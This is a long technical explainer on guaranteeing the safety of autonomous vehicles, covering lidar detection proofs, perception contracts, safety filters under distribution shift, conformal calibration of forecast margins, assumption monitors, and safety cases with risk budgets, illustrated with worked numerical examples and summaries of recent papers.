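A rotating lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. For each direction, the program starts from the lowest beam and calculates the slope of the line between each pair of neighbouring points where the beams land. On flat ground the slope is 0°. When the slope changes by more than 10° from one line to the next, the program marks the upper point as part of an obstacle. If two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle, the line between those points is vertical, so the slope has risen from 0° to 90° in at most two steps. At least one step must be 45° or more, far above the threshold.

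The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle further away must be taller for two of them to hit it. This gives the rule that the program always detects an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

$$y \;\ge\; kx + b ,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts this model to air taxis.

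The proof assumes that every beam that hits something within range returns a measurable signal. Glass, very dark surfaces and fog can violate this assumption, and haze alone can cut the range to about a tenth. At least one beam must also hit the ground in front of the obstacle, so the car needs other sensors for the first few metres. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit, which means just under 20 cm at 75 m for the lidar in the study.

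Bansal and colleagues checked the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, 7,402 passed an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. They attributed 153 mismatches to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. The count includes the same objects in consecutive frames, so it represents far fewer than 7,565 independent tests. The labels also cover mainly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, most of which are much taller than the detection limit of less than 0.5 m, so the test provides little evidence about low debris.

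### From detection distance to a speed limit

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this detector in the safety layer that Bansal and colleagues later extended with lane information. The layer brakes for obstacles that the main driving software misses. It also limits the car's speed using the formula for $v_{\max}$ above, where $D$ is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin.

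For an obstacle 0.75 m high, a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). That speed implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. Its 32 beams cover about 41°. If evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 0.5 m apart at 21 m but 2.3 m apart at 100 m, so a low, distant obstacle can fit between them. A lidar with more closely spaced beams would allow a higher speed.

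The assumed delay of 10 ms is too short for the measured software. In the worst case, detection took 38 ms and the remaining steps almost 10 ms. A total delay of 48 ms lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. These times exclude waiting for sensor data, which would lower the limit to 16.7 m/s if it added another 100 ms.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues hid a stationary vehicle from the main software's output. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the car with the safety layer had the same outcomes as one that braked immediately. At higher speeds, it collided more often than the other car.

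The proof does not cover approaching obstacles. It also does not cover the steps after the algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, in which it groups points and filters out noise. A mistake in those later steps could remove a real obstacle.

The layer also stops braking once the main software detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it, because the layer can't determine whether swerving or stopping would cause a worse collision. Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among the cases that motivated their work, but the layer might not have prevented it, because Uber's software had detected an object at the pedestrian's position and predicted the wrong path for it.

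### Space that the sensors cannot see

Even a perfect detector can't detect what is behind a parked van. Bansal and colleagues note that a car doesn't need to detect an obstacle completely hidden by another, because avoiding the visible one also avoids the hidden one. This reasoning holds for traffic behind a solid barrier, but a pedestrian behind a van can walk out, so the car needs a limit that accounts for a pedestrian who may not be there.

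The usual solution is to assume that a road user is at the edge of the hidden area and apply the ordinary limits. On a bend where the driver's view ends after 20 m, assuming a stationary car at that point limits the speed in the running example to 12.8 m/s.

Imaginary pedestrians are more restrictive. Suppose the car passes a van that hides an area 2 m from the car's path, and a pedestrian could run out at 2 m/s. The pedestrian would reach the path after 1 s. If the car takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within that time only if it was travelling at 3 m/s (11 km/h) or less. If the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s instead, the limit rises to 5.6 m/s.

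Few drivers slow to 11 km/h beside every parked van, and a car that did so would obstruct traffic. Someone therefore has to decide which hidden road users the guarantee covers and what maximum speed to assume for them, even if better sensors shrink the hidden area.

### Perception contracts

A single error bound for all situations has to cover the worst one. A perception contract can instead describe how the possible errors depend on the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function $M$ that gives a set of possible measurements for each true state $x$. It must meet two conditions:

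$$\text{conformance: } h(x,e) \in M(x), \qquad \text{correctness: } f(x, g(y)) \in R \;\text{ for every } y \in M(x) .$$

In this definition, $h$ is the perception software, $e$ is the environment (such as the weather), and $g$ is the controller. $R$ is a set of safe states, and both conditions must hold for every state in $R$. Conformance means the contract includes every measurement the software can produce. Correctness means no measurement in the contract can make the controller take the car out of $R$. Together, the two conditions keep the car safe by induction.

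Engineers can use a perception contract before deployment to find out where a system is unsafe. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) does this for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates, and its method can identify dangerous conditions such as a low sun.

A car's true state is unknown while it is driving, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract. They find all the states that could have produced a given measurement and base the control on the riskiest one. If a measured gap of 27 m could come from any true gap between 26 and 28 m, the controller uses 26 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned reversed contracts for safe control.

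A usable contract needs a distance within which the software is certain to detect a vehicle, such as the one the lidar proof provides. The measurement "no vehicle ahead" is consistent with every state in which the software could miss a vehicle. If the software can miss a vehicle at any distance, the riskiest of these states has a vehicle directly in front of the car, and the car can never move.

Miao and colleagues tested their method in simulated car following, using neural networks to detect vehicles and lanes in camera images. They selected 45 scenarios in which the original system had broken a safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and in those the journey took only 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the true state lay outside the set that their method considered possible. They learned these sets from data with a neural network,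 so they had empirical evidence of conformance but no proof. The method clearly improved on the original system, but 12 failures in 45 scenarios are far too many for a certificate.

### When only error rates are known

For many detectors, nobody can give a bound on the error that always holds, but engineers can measure how often each type of error occurs. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled data to calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each perception output in each true state. During operation, their program tracks every probability distribution over the current state that is consistent with these intervals and with past outputs. It permits an action only if the action is safe with at least a chosen probability under all of these distributions.

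If a detector misses none of 1,000 labelled obstacles, and the examples are independent, engineers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 0.3%. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an obstacle ahead. If the detector reports a clear road, that chance falls to at most about 1 in 33,000 (ignoring false alarms). After a second clear report, it falls to about 1 in 11 million.

The second figure relies on the assumption that, given the true state, the detector's errors are independent from one moment to the next. This is often false on the road. A detector that misses a white lorry against a bright sky will probably miss it in the next image too, in which case the second report adds almost no information. Engineers could expand the state to include whatever makes the lorry hard to see, but they would first have to know what that is.

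The guarantee also requires exactly known dynamics and finitely many states, actions and outputs. It covers a limited number of steps and holds only if the true error rates are within the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four small problems, including an aircraft that follows a runway centreline, and found it safer than existing methods. The version with the guarantee was too slow for their largest models. A faster version checks only a sample of the possible probabilities and lacks the guarantee. A car among other road users has far more possible states than any of these test problems.

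### Finding out which detections matter

Proving that a detector never misses an object may be unnecessary, because many misses would not change what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the important locations by inserting hypothetical objects into the planner's input. If an object at some location would change the planner's action, the system needs to look there carefully.

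In the running example, suppose the planner wants to hold 15 m/s. A stationary object in the lane changes the corrected action only if it is less than 26.25 m away. The sensitive area is therefore the part of the lane up to that distance, which can be calculated before the sensors detect anything. The area is longer at higher speeds. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, the area is empty, because another obstacle could not make it brake harder.

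The program starts with a quick, low-resolution scan of the camera image. It then examines the sensitive area and the detections that justify the current action at high resolution, since one of those detections might be false. If the action changes, the sensitive area changes too, and the program repeats the process until the action stops changing.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that the final action is the one the planner would have chosen if the program had examined the whole image at high resolution. The proof requires four conditions:

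1. Objects that would not change the action individually do not change it together.
2. The detections selected as the reason for the action are enough to justify it, even if the others turn out to be false.
3. The detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one.
4. The examined regions include every object that could change the action.

The first two hold for a braking controller in which the most urgent object determines the action. A filter that applies the lowest of several acceleration limits works the same way. The last two hold only approximately for real images, and the program doesn't check them while the vehicle is driving.

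On three sets of driving data, the method chose the same action as the full high-resolution scan in about 98% of frames, while processing about a quarter as many pixels. This saves computation, but about one frame in 50 still led to a different action. The high-resolution detector used for comparison can also miss objects. If it misses a pedestrian, the method can choose the same action as the full scan and the car will still not brake.

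Engineers could make the sensing easier to verify by concentrating on proving detection in the sensitive area, where a missed object would change the corrected action, instead of everywhere the sensors can reach. Pham Cong and colleagues look for this area by placing hypothetical objects of one size and one closing speed on a grid of locations, which can miss parts of it. Engineers would therefore have to test objects of every relevant size and speed.

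## What survives when conditions differ from the training data

The vehicle will meet conditions that differ from those in its training and calibration data. This difference, called distribution shift, can come from the weather, a new city, worn brakes or the filter's own corrections. How much it weakens the guarantee depends on which parts it affects, because some parts are algebra and others rest on measurements or assumptions.

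| Part of the guarantee | What it rests on | A shift that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected output satisfies the limits | Algebra and a working solver | No change on the road |
| A permitted output will exist at the next step | A model of the vehicle and its brakes | Rain, ice or a heavy load |
| Other road users stay within the positions the limits allow for | Assumed bounds on their speed and behaviour | A cyclist riding the wrong way |
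| Sensing errors stay within their margin | Proven or measured error bounds | Fog |
| Forecasts stay within their margin | A sample of past forecasts | A city where people drive differently |

### Shifts that only degrade the planner

Because projection works for any finite proposal, a shift in conditions that affects only the planner can't make the corrected output break the limits. If snow makes the network produce unusable proposals, the filter intervenes more often and the car drives badly, but the corrected output stays within the limits.

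A filter with slack variables needs more care, because a shift in conditions can produce proposals worse than any the engineers planned for when they chose the linear penalty $\lambda_1$. In the running example, if a range check rejects every proposal above 20 m/s², a penalty of 39 is large enough for any proposal that reaches the filter.

Few changes in conditions affect only the planner. Ghalan and colleagues found that cars steered by networks trained only in clear weather left their lane at night and in low sun on both simulated roads. A projection with correct lane limits would have kept those cars in their lanes. But darkness can also cause errors in the network that finds the lane edges, in which case the projection enforces the wrong limits. Engineers can rely on the projection only if the limits come from a source the change doesn't affect, such as a map and an accurate position.

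### Constraints imposed only in training

Developers can also use the projection during training and then run the network without a filter. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) alternate two kinds of training step. One moves the network's actions towards the expert's, and the other moves them towards their projections onto the permitted set. They prove that, under certain conditions, the actions eventually satisfy the constraints at the training states, but the proof doesn't cover other states.

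They tested this on a simulated racing car, where leaving the track or facing backwards counted as a violation.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 5.171 s |
| Expert with a runtime filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Network imitating the expert | 55 of 360 | 5.144 s |
| Network imitating the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 5.189 s |
| Network trained with alternating steps | 7 of 720 | 5.139 s |

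The fourth row shows that training on safe examples does not produce a safe network. The alternating method did much better and was 1.5% faster than the filtered expert, but it failed in 1% of episodes on the training track. Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that racing does not meet the conditions of their proof and recommend keeping a runtime filter as a fallback.

### When the physics changes

A runtime filter has its own weakness, which is the vehicle model. Suppose the road in the running example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², while the filter still assumes 6. The filter permits an acceleration of 0.54 m/s², as before. After one cycle the car is travelling at 15.27 m/s with 19.43 m left. If it then brakes as hard as the road allows, it reaches the obstacle at

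$$\sqrt{15.27^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 19.43} \;\approx\; 8.8 \text{ m/s}.$$

No component malfunctioned, and the action satisfied every limit the filter checked. A car that braked fully from the start, regardless of the certificate, would have hit the obstacle at 3 m/s.

*Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) reports a similar test on a simulated wheeled robot. The method draws eight short action sequences from a diffusion planner, checks each one against a barrier condition, and executes the one that a second network ranks highest among those that pass, normally without correcting it. With an accurate vehicle model, the robot never entered a forbidden zone. When the actuators delivered only 70% of each command but the checks still assumed 100%, the robot broke the constraint in up to 38% of episodes, depending on the planner.

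A version that looks further ahead reduced this to at most 6.4%. It favors actions that are likely to let the planner keep finding safe ones, so the robot stays further from situations that require its full control authority. This extra margin is useful, but no theorem guarantees it once the model is wrong.

Engineers can restore the guarantee by assuming the weaker braking everywhere. With 27 m of clear road and a 0.5 s cycle, the highest constant speed falls from 15.2 to 12.8 m/s, so the car drives 16% slower even on dry roads. They can instead restrict the ODD to dry roads, but then the car must recognise a wet one.

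### Margins calibrated on past data

Nobody has a physical bound on errors in forecasting other road users that is both certain and tight, so engineers often use conformal prediction. This method turns a sample of past errors into a margin that holds with a chosen probability.

Suppose a network forecasts the path of the car ahead, and engineers record its largest error in each of 199 calibration episodes. They want a margin that a new episode will exceed with a probability of at most 5%. With $K$ episodes and an allowed error rate $\delta$, the rule is to sort the errors and take the one with rank

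$$\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 200 \times 0.95 \rceil = 190 .$$

If the 190th smallest error is 1.8 m, the margin is 1.8 m. The new episode makes 200 in total, and its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the margin only if its rank is from 191 to 200, a probability of 10 in 200.

The argument works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires the episodes to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of the 200 is equally likely. They are not exchangeable if the calibration episodes come from summer and the new one comes from winter.

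A standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance between summer and winter errors is 0.1, then the probability of staying within the margin can fall by at most 0.1:

$$P_{\text{winter}}(\text{error} \le 1.8) \;\ge\; P_{\text{summer}}(\text{error} \le 1.8) - 0.1 \;\ge\; 0.95 - 0.1 = 0.85 .$$

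The guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to 85%, so the permitted share of failures triples. A larger margin from the same data can't restore the 95%, because that would require 105% coverage in summer. If the distance were 0.03, engineers could keep the 95% guarantee by calibrating for 98% and using the 196th smallest error.

Error rates can be too high even without a shift. In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2020) trained a network on more than 140,000 three-second stretches of driving from a US highway to list the manoeuvres a car might make next. They used a related method to set the network's thresholds, and proved with 99% confidence that it omits the actual manoeuvre at most 0.039% of the time. At one forecast every three seconds, that would allow about one omission every two hours for each nearby car. They call their error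 rate too high for real driving, though they point out that an unpredicted manoeuvre doesn't necessarily cause a crash. Their bound also applies only to new data from the same distribution.

### Margins for a whole drive

A margin that holds at each moment with 99% probability may fail at some point in most drives. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 moments would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

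In Moroncelli and Roveda's simulation of a robot arm working near a moving obstacle, with 99% margins for each step, at least one forecast error exceeded its margin in 56.5% of episodes. They then scored each calibration episode by its largest error, scaled so that errors at different forecast horizons are comparable, and applied the rank rule to whole episodes. The resulting margins were 1.3 times as large, and errors exceeded them in 4.5% of episodes, close to the 5% target. The arm completed its task without breaking the constraint in 64% of episodes, down from 70%.

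There were no collisions with either set of margins, so the experiment supports the calibration but doesn't show that it prevents crashes. The theorem also limits the probability of a violation only to

$$5\% + P(\text{the robot's own motion differs too much from its prediction}) .$$

Nobody calibrated the second term, which was about 12% in this test. That made the guarantee closer to 17% than to 5%, mostly because of the robot's model of itself rather than the forecasts.

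### Calibration that allows for a shift

Several versions of conformal prediction replace exchangeability with a weaker assumption.

To use the *weighted* versions, engineers must know how much more or less common each condition is in use than in the calibration data. Suppose 20% of the calibration episodes were rainy, 5% of all episodes failed, and every failure happened in rain. The failure rate in rain was then 25%, so if 60% of episodes in use are rainy, the car will fail in 15% of them overall. Engineers can correct for this by counting each rainy calibration episode three times and each dry one half a time. The correction assumes that rain affects the forecasts the same way as before, and it can't help with snow if the calibration data contain none.

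*Adaptive* versions need no knowledge of the shift because they adjust the margin during operation. With a target of 5%, the program might lower its working error rate by 0.95 percentage points after each failure, which enlarges the margin, and raise it by 0.05 points after each success. These changes balance when one forecast in 20 fails. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. A car that spends 5% of its time in fog could fail on every forecast there and still meet the target. The margin also grows only after a failure, which can already have caused a crash.

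*Robust* versions cover every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. With a suitable distance measure, the correction is simple. If a shift makes each error at most 0.4 m larger, adding 0.4 m to the margin preserves the 95% guarantee. But someone has to supply the 0.4 m figure, and Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) state in *When Environments Shift* that it can't be known without prior knowledge.

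They estimate it by assuming that the shift follows something the car can observe, such as traffic density. A diffusion model learns how forecast errors vary with this quantity. During operation, it generates artificial calibration errors for the current conditions, and the program adds a margin for the difference between the generated errors and real ones. If no data exist for the current conditions, the program estimates that difference from the nearest conditions that do have data. This is reasonable when the current conditions fall between known ones, but risky when they fall outside that range.

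Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a simulator with one controlled vehicle and two moving obstacles, aiming for 90% coverage in ten environments with shifted obstacle paths. With calibration data from a single environment, the vehicle often broke the safety constraint when it followed its first plan to the end. Replanning at every step prevented many of these violations even though forecast errors still exceeded the margins, so a low collision count does not show that the margins held. The robust margins reached 90% coverage in all ten environments, with almost no violations. Five environments were new to the diffusion model, but four of those lay between ones it had trained on. The proof also assumes that the planner finds a permitted plan at every step.

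### Shifts that the filter causes

A safety filter can create a shift from the training data even on ordinary roads. Developers usually record that data without a filter, so each correction may put the vehicle in a situation the data doesn't cover. When Römer and colleagues tested a robot arm, pushing it off its path reduced task completion even more in simulation than in the real sorting task. The simulated arm completed 70% of tasks with no safety intervention, 69% with the braking filter and 4% with the filter that pushed it off its path.

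Moroncelli and Roveda's mathematical explanation is that a projection puts corrected actions exactly on the boundary of the permitted set, where a planner that draws actions from a continuous distribution has zero probability of proposing one. Selecting from eight of the planner's own proposals avoids this, because no type of action becomes more than eight times as likely as it would be if the planner drew certified actions at random.

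This kind of shift can reduce safety as well as performance if the constraints don't cover every hazard. In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to avoid a no-fly zone. The filter enforced only the zone and left the planner to avoid the floor, the ceiling and a central obstacle. It kept the quadrotor out of the zone in every flight, but its changes to the thrust led to crashes in 56% of them. With the look-ahead method, 93% of flights succeeded.

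Selection also fails if the planner never proposes a safe way round an obstacle, and the program then has to fall back on a correction or a backup manoeuvre. Another remedy is to train the planner with the filter active, which helped the drone with little training data. *FAITH* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning so that the planner can adapt to the filter's interventions. But its filter is a learned approximation, so the paper's safety proof doesn't apply to the deployed controller.

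Corrections also change what other people do. If a car starts leaving more room, pedestrians may step out in front of it more often, and margins calibrated on their earlier behaviour will be out of date. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes the resulting circle, in which new calibration data change the car's behaviour, which makes the data out of date again.

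Both papers propose recalibrating repeatedly. Whether the margin converges depends on how strongly people react. Suppose the car needs a margin of 1 m plus half the margin it currently keeps. Starting from 1 m, the margin grows to 1.5 m, then 1.75 m, and approaches 2 m. If the car instead needs 1 m plus 1.2 times its current margin, the margin grows without limit and the car eventually stops moving. Binny derives conditions under which the process converges. *Certify, Then Select* avoids the problem in its episode margins by assuming that the obstacle ignores the robot, which is reasonable for a machine on a fixed path but not for a pedestrian.

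### Monitoring the assumptions

Many assumptions can fail without any visible fault, so engineers can give each one its own monitor. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, outlines this approach for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The vehicle's safety proof assumes, among other things, that it responds to commands as modelled, that distance errors stay within a bound, and that the sonar neither misses obstacles nor detects ones that aren't there.

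A failed assumption does not always matter. The assumption about missed obstacles matters only when the vehicle currently detects no obstacle, and the assumption about invented obstacles matters only when it detects one. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore write a logical formula for which assumptions count at each moment, and combine only the monitors for those assumptions. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two obstacle cases, but the explanation beside it is clear.) The result is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, so a low value is a warning but does not prove that the vehicle is in danger.

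Murky water can cause missed obstacles and wrong distances at the same time, so it would be wrong to multiply the monitors' probabilities as if their failures were independent. Adding the probabilities of failure, as for the whole certificate, is safe even when the failures are related. Three monitors with 99% confidence each give at least 97% together. But each monitor's 99% comes from calibration data, so the monitors can also be overconfident when conditions differ from that data.

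Some assumptions are hard to check before the vehicle depends on them. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to test the vehicle model by comparing commands with responses. But on a road that allows braking at up to 4 m/s², a car told to brake at 2 m/s² slows down almost exactly as commanded. The response clearly differs from the command only when the controller asks for more than 4 m/s². In the running example, that happens with 19.43 m left, when the car needs 29 m to stop.

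An earlier warning, for example from a rain sensor, is useful only if the car has room to act on it. To slow from 15 to 12.8 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s², the car needs 2.2 s and about 30 m, so it must start slowing at least that far before the wet road, while the original assumptions still hold. If the warning comes later, engineers must have verified the exit manoeuvre for weaker braking. The right manoeuvre also depends on what failed. Stopping in the lane may be sensible if a camera fails, but braking hard on ice is not. Ruchkin and colleagues leave the choice of response as an open question.

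### Filters that grow stricter as confidence falls

A gentler response is to let the filter become more cautious when the planner meets something unfamiliar. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, do this with a barrier function $h$ and the condition

$$h_{t+1} \;\ge\; (1-\gamma)\,h_t , \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1 .$$

If $h$ is a clearance of 1 m, $\gamma = 0.55$ lets it shrink to 0.45 m in one step, while $\gamma = 0.08$ lets it shrink only to 0.92 m. Both settings keep $h$ from becoming negative, so both are safe as long as the filter's model is right. A second network, an autoencoder, sets $\gamma$ between these values. It compresses each sensor reading and then reconstructs it, accurately for readings like those in the training data and poorly for unfamiliar ones. A large reconstruction error means low confidence and results in a small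 $\gamma$.

The filter was tested in a simulator for F1TENTH cars, which are small autonomous racing cars. The planner trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, then drove on tracks with sharp corners in both directions. The filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05 throughout, even in a second set of laps where the actual value was 0.6.

| Filter | Laps completed, normal grip | Lap time | Laps completed, reduced grip | Lap time |
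|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 60 | 23.6 s | 0 of 60 | – |
| Always strict ($\gamma = 0.08$) | 60 of 60 | 31.4 s | 60 of 60 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive ($\gamma = 0.55$) | 60 of 60 | 30.4 s | 48 of 60 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with confidence | 60 of 60 | 30.2 s | 60 of 60 | 30.8 s |

With reduced grip, the permissive filter crashed in 10 laps and ran out of time in two. The varying filter completed every lap and was slightly faster than the strict one, by under 2% with reduced grip and 4% with normal grip. Sixty laps without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of almost 5%, and Borquez and Fisac describe the results as preliminary.

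The running example shows how a stricter filter, meaning one with a smaller $\gamma$, can help when the vehicle model is wrong. With the barrier function $h = d - v^2/12$ and $\gamma = 2$ per second, the car can hold 15 m/s until it is 26.25 m from the obstacle. It needs 28.1 m to stop on the wet road, so it will crash. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, it has to start slowing at 48.75 m and stops in time, even though the filter still overestimates how hard the car can brake.

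The autoencoder in the experiment could not detect friction. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and the car happened to need the most grip there. Borquez and Fisac state that, outside the ODD, their method requires confidence to be low wherever the filter's model is wrong.

Black ice on a familiar road violates that condition. The lidar readings look like the training data, so confidence is high and the filter switches to its most permissive setting when the car needs the most margin. A fixed strict filter would be safer there. Engineers could avoid this problem by monitoring grip separately and using the stricter of the two resulting settings, but the grip monitor would still need to detect ice before the car has to brake.

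## How the pieces are assembled into a safety case

The certificate for a projected planner depends on seven assumptions. Before the car goes on the road, its developers have to argue in a safety case that these assumptions hold. British regulators began to require safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. Developers of driverless cars now write them too.

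### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system, which engineers divide into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A claim is called a *goal* and goes in a rectangle. A *strategy*, in a parallelogram, explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and a *solution*, in a circle, refers to a piece of evidence such as a proof or a test report. Rounded boxes hold the *context*, such as the ODD. Ovals marked "A" hold *assumptions*, which are accepted without support. A small diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

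For the car in the running example, one goal could be "The car always has a permitted action". The strategy is induction over control cycles, and the solution is the proof that full braking preserves the margin $d - v^2/12$. The context is an ODD of dry roads, and the assumption is that the brakes can deliver 6 m/s² of deceleration.

On a wet road, a car may brake less hard than its safety proof assumes, so it can crash even though the proof is correct. A safety engineer therefore has to justify the proof's assumptions, and simply recording them in ovals on the safety-case diagram is an easy way to avoid doing so. Good practice is to turn each assumption into a goal with its own evidence. Reviewers then look for *defeaters*, which are facts that would make a claim false or stop the evidence from supporting it. For example, a wet road is a defeater for the claim about braking.

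The table applies this to an invented car with an ODD of dry, mapped roads and speed limits up to 60 km/h. The seven subclaims in the table are the certificate's seven assumptions.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** in its ODD, the car causes fewer than one harmful event per 10 million hours | Subclaims 1 to 7, and crash records | A type of harm that no subclaim covers |
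| 1. Any output within the limits is safe until the next correction | Analysis of hazards and traffic law; proof that the limits follow from them | A missing rule, or two rules in the wrong order of priority |
| 2. The solver returns a permitted output in time | Proof of an iteration limit; a separate check of each answer; timing tests on the car's computer | A late answer, or a unit error after the check |
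| 3. A permitted output will exist at the next step | Proof that the safe set is control invariant | Limits added later without a new proof |
| 4. The car follows the output to within a known error | Track tests; monitoring of commands against responses | Worn tyres or a heavy load |
| 5. Forecasts and other limits from networks stay within their margins | Calibration on recorded drives; monitoring | A city where people drive differently |
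| 6. Sensing errors stay within their bounds | Proof of a detection distance; tests on labelled data | Fog, or a pedestrian hidden by a van |
| 7. The car operates only in its ODD | Weather and map restrictions; monitoring | A sudden downpour |

Only rows 2 and 3 rely mainly on proof. Row 1 is the most difficult because it connects the mathematics to the real world. Engineers cannot prove that they have thought of every hazard, even when they can prove that a limit prevents a particular collision.

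### What projection contributes

None of the seven subclaims depends on how good the planner's proposals are, so developers can retrain the planner, which they may do every few weeks, without repeating the proofs. If the safety claim were about the network itself, each new version would start with no evidence from the road.

This works only if the interface stays the same. The new planner must produce the same quantities, in the same units and coordinate frame, at the same rate, and it must not supply any of the limits. Many end-to-end networks compute the car's trajectory and the forecasts for other road users in shared layers, so retraining changes both. Engineers would then have to recalibrate the margins behind subclaim 5. They can do this by running the new network on the old recordings. But if they try many versions and release the one that happens to need the smallest margin on those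 recordings, that margin will tend to be too small. They can avoid this by choosing the version first and then calibrating it on fresh recordings.

A new planner can also weaken an assumption without changing the interface. If it takes narrow streets more often or drives closer to cyclists, the car encounters situations that were rare when engineers measured the sensing and forecasting errors. If its proposals are worse, the filter brakes more often, which raises the risk of the car being hit from behind. Developers still need to test each version, but they can focus on these changes.

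### Planners that take instructions

Some recent planners accept spoken or written instructions, which adds claims to the safety case. These vision-language-action (VLA) models take in camera images and text and output both a driving action and a verbal explanation. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides reusable GSN templates for them. One template is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone is standing behind it, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both have placeholders for the details of a particular system.

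Yu and colleagues' method, RAISE, starts with hazard analysis and risk assessment, a standard automotive procedure in which engineers list malfunctions and rate how severe, likely and controllable the results would be. They add a list of "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. They then create a goal for each of nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. An algorithm fills in the templates and looks for evidence for every goal at the bottom of the diagram.

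Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a research model that drives using a camera. The top goal is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in the CARLA simulator, where other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Even a complete case of this kind would not support a claim about public roads. They also report no new tests of how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction, so the paper's contribution is the structure of the argument. They leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, though a passenger could easily give an ambiguous one.

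A projection would make part of this argument easier. If a passenger tells the car to reverse towards a child, the limit on backward motion applies whether or not the network detects the danger. The argument still depends on how the network handles instructions that no limit covers and those that can change the limits, such as "go round that bus".

### A risk budget

The top claim in the table allows $10^{-7}$ harmful events per hour. For comparison, Ghalan and colleagues cite a motorway figure of one fatal accident per 662 million km, which is about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour at 100 km/h.

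Suppose engineers divide the allowance equally among subclaims 4 to 7, which rest mainly on measurement, so that each gets $2.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour. The first three subclaims get nothing, which is reasonable for the arithmetic in subclaims 2 and 3 but optimistic for subclaim 1.

To support one share by driving alone, engineers need enough hours without a harmful failure. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when $\lambda$ equals the limit, so

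$$T \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \;=\; \frac{3.0}{2.5 \times 10^{-8}} \;\approx\; 120 \text{ million hours}.$$

A single failure in those 120 million hours would raise the requirement to about 190 million hours. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) said Waymo's automated system was driving about two million miles per week. At an average of 20 mph, that is 100,000 hours a week, so 120 million hours would take 23 years. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the company's total by August 2026 at more than 200 million miles, or about 10 million hours at the same speed. Those miles cover many software versions, and they count towards a share only if the relevant parts stayed the same.

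Dividing the budget makes testing harder if driving is the only evidence. Demonstrating the whole allowance of $10^{-7}$ would take 30 million hours, a quarter of the time needed for one share. If the four shares rest on separate tests, each with 95% confidence, engineers can be only 80% confident that all four hold. Raising this to 95% requires 98.75% confidence in each, or about 175 million hours per share. Dividing the budget helps only when other kinds of evidence can support some of the shares. If proofs showed that two of the four risks were negligible, the other two could have $5 \times 10^{-8}$ each, which would halve the driving needed per share.

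An assumption takes less time to verify if few of its failures lead to harm, but engineers also need evidence of how few do. If only one forecasting failure in 10,000 led to harm, forecasts could fail up to $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ times per hour, and 12,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show that they stay within that limit. Showing with 95% confidence that at most one failure in 10,000 leads to harm takes about 30,000 failures without harm. At the permitted rate, those would take 120 million hours to occur on the road.

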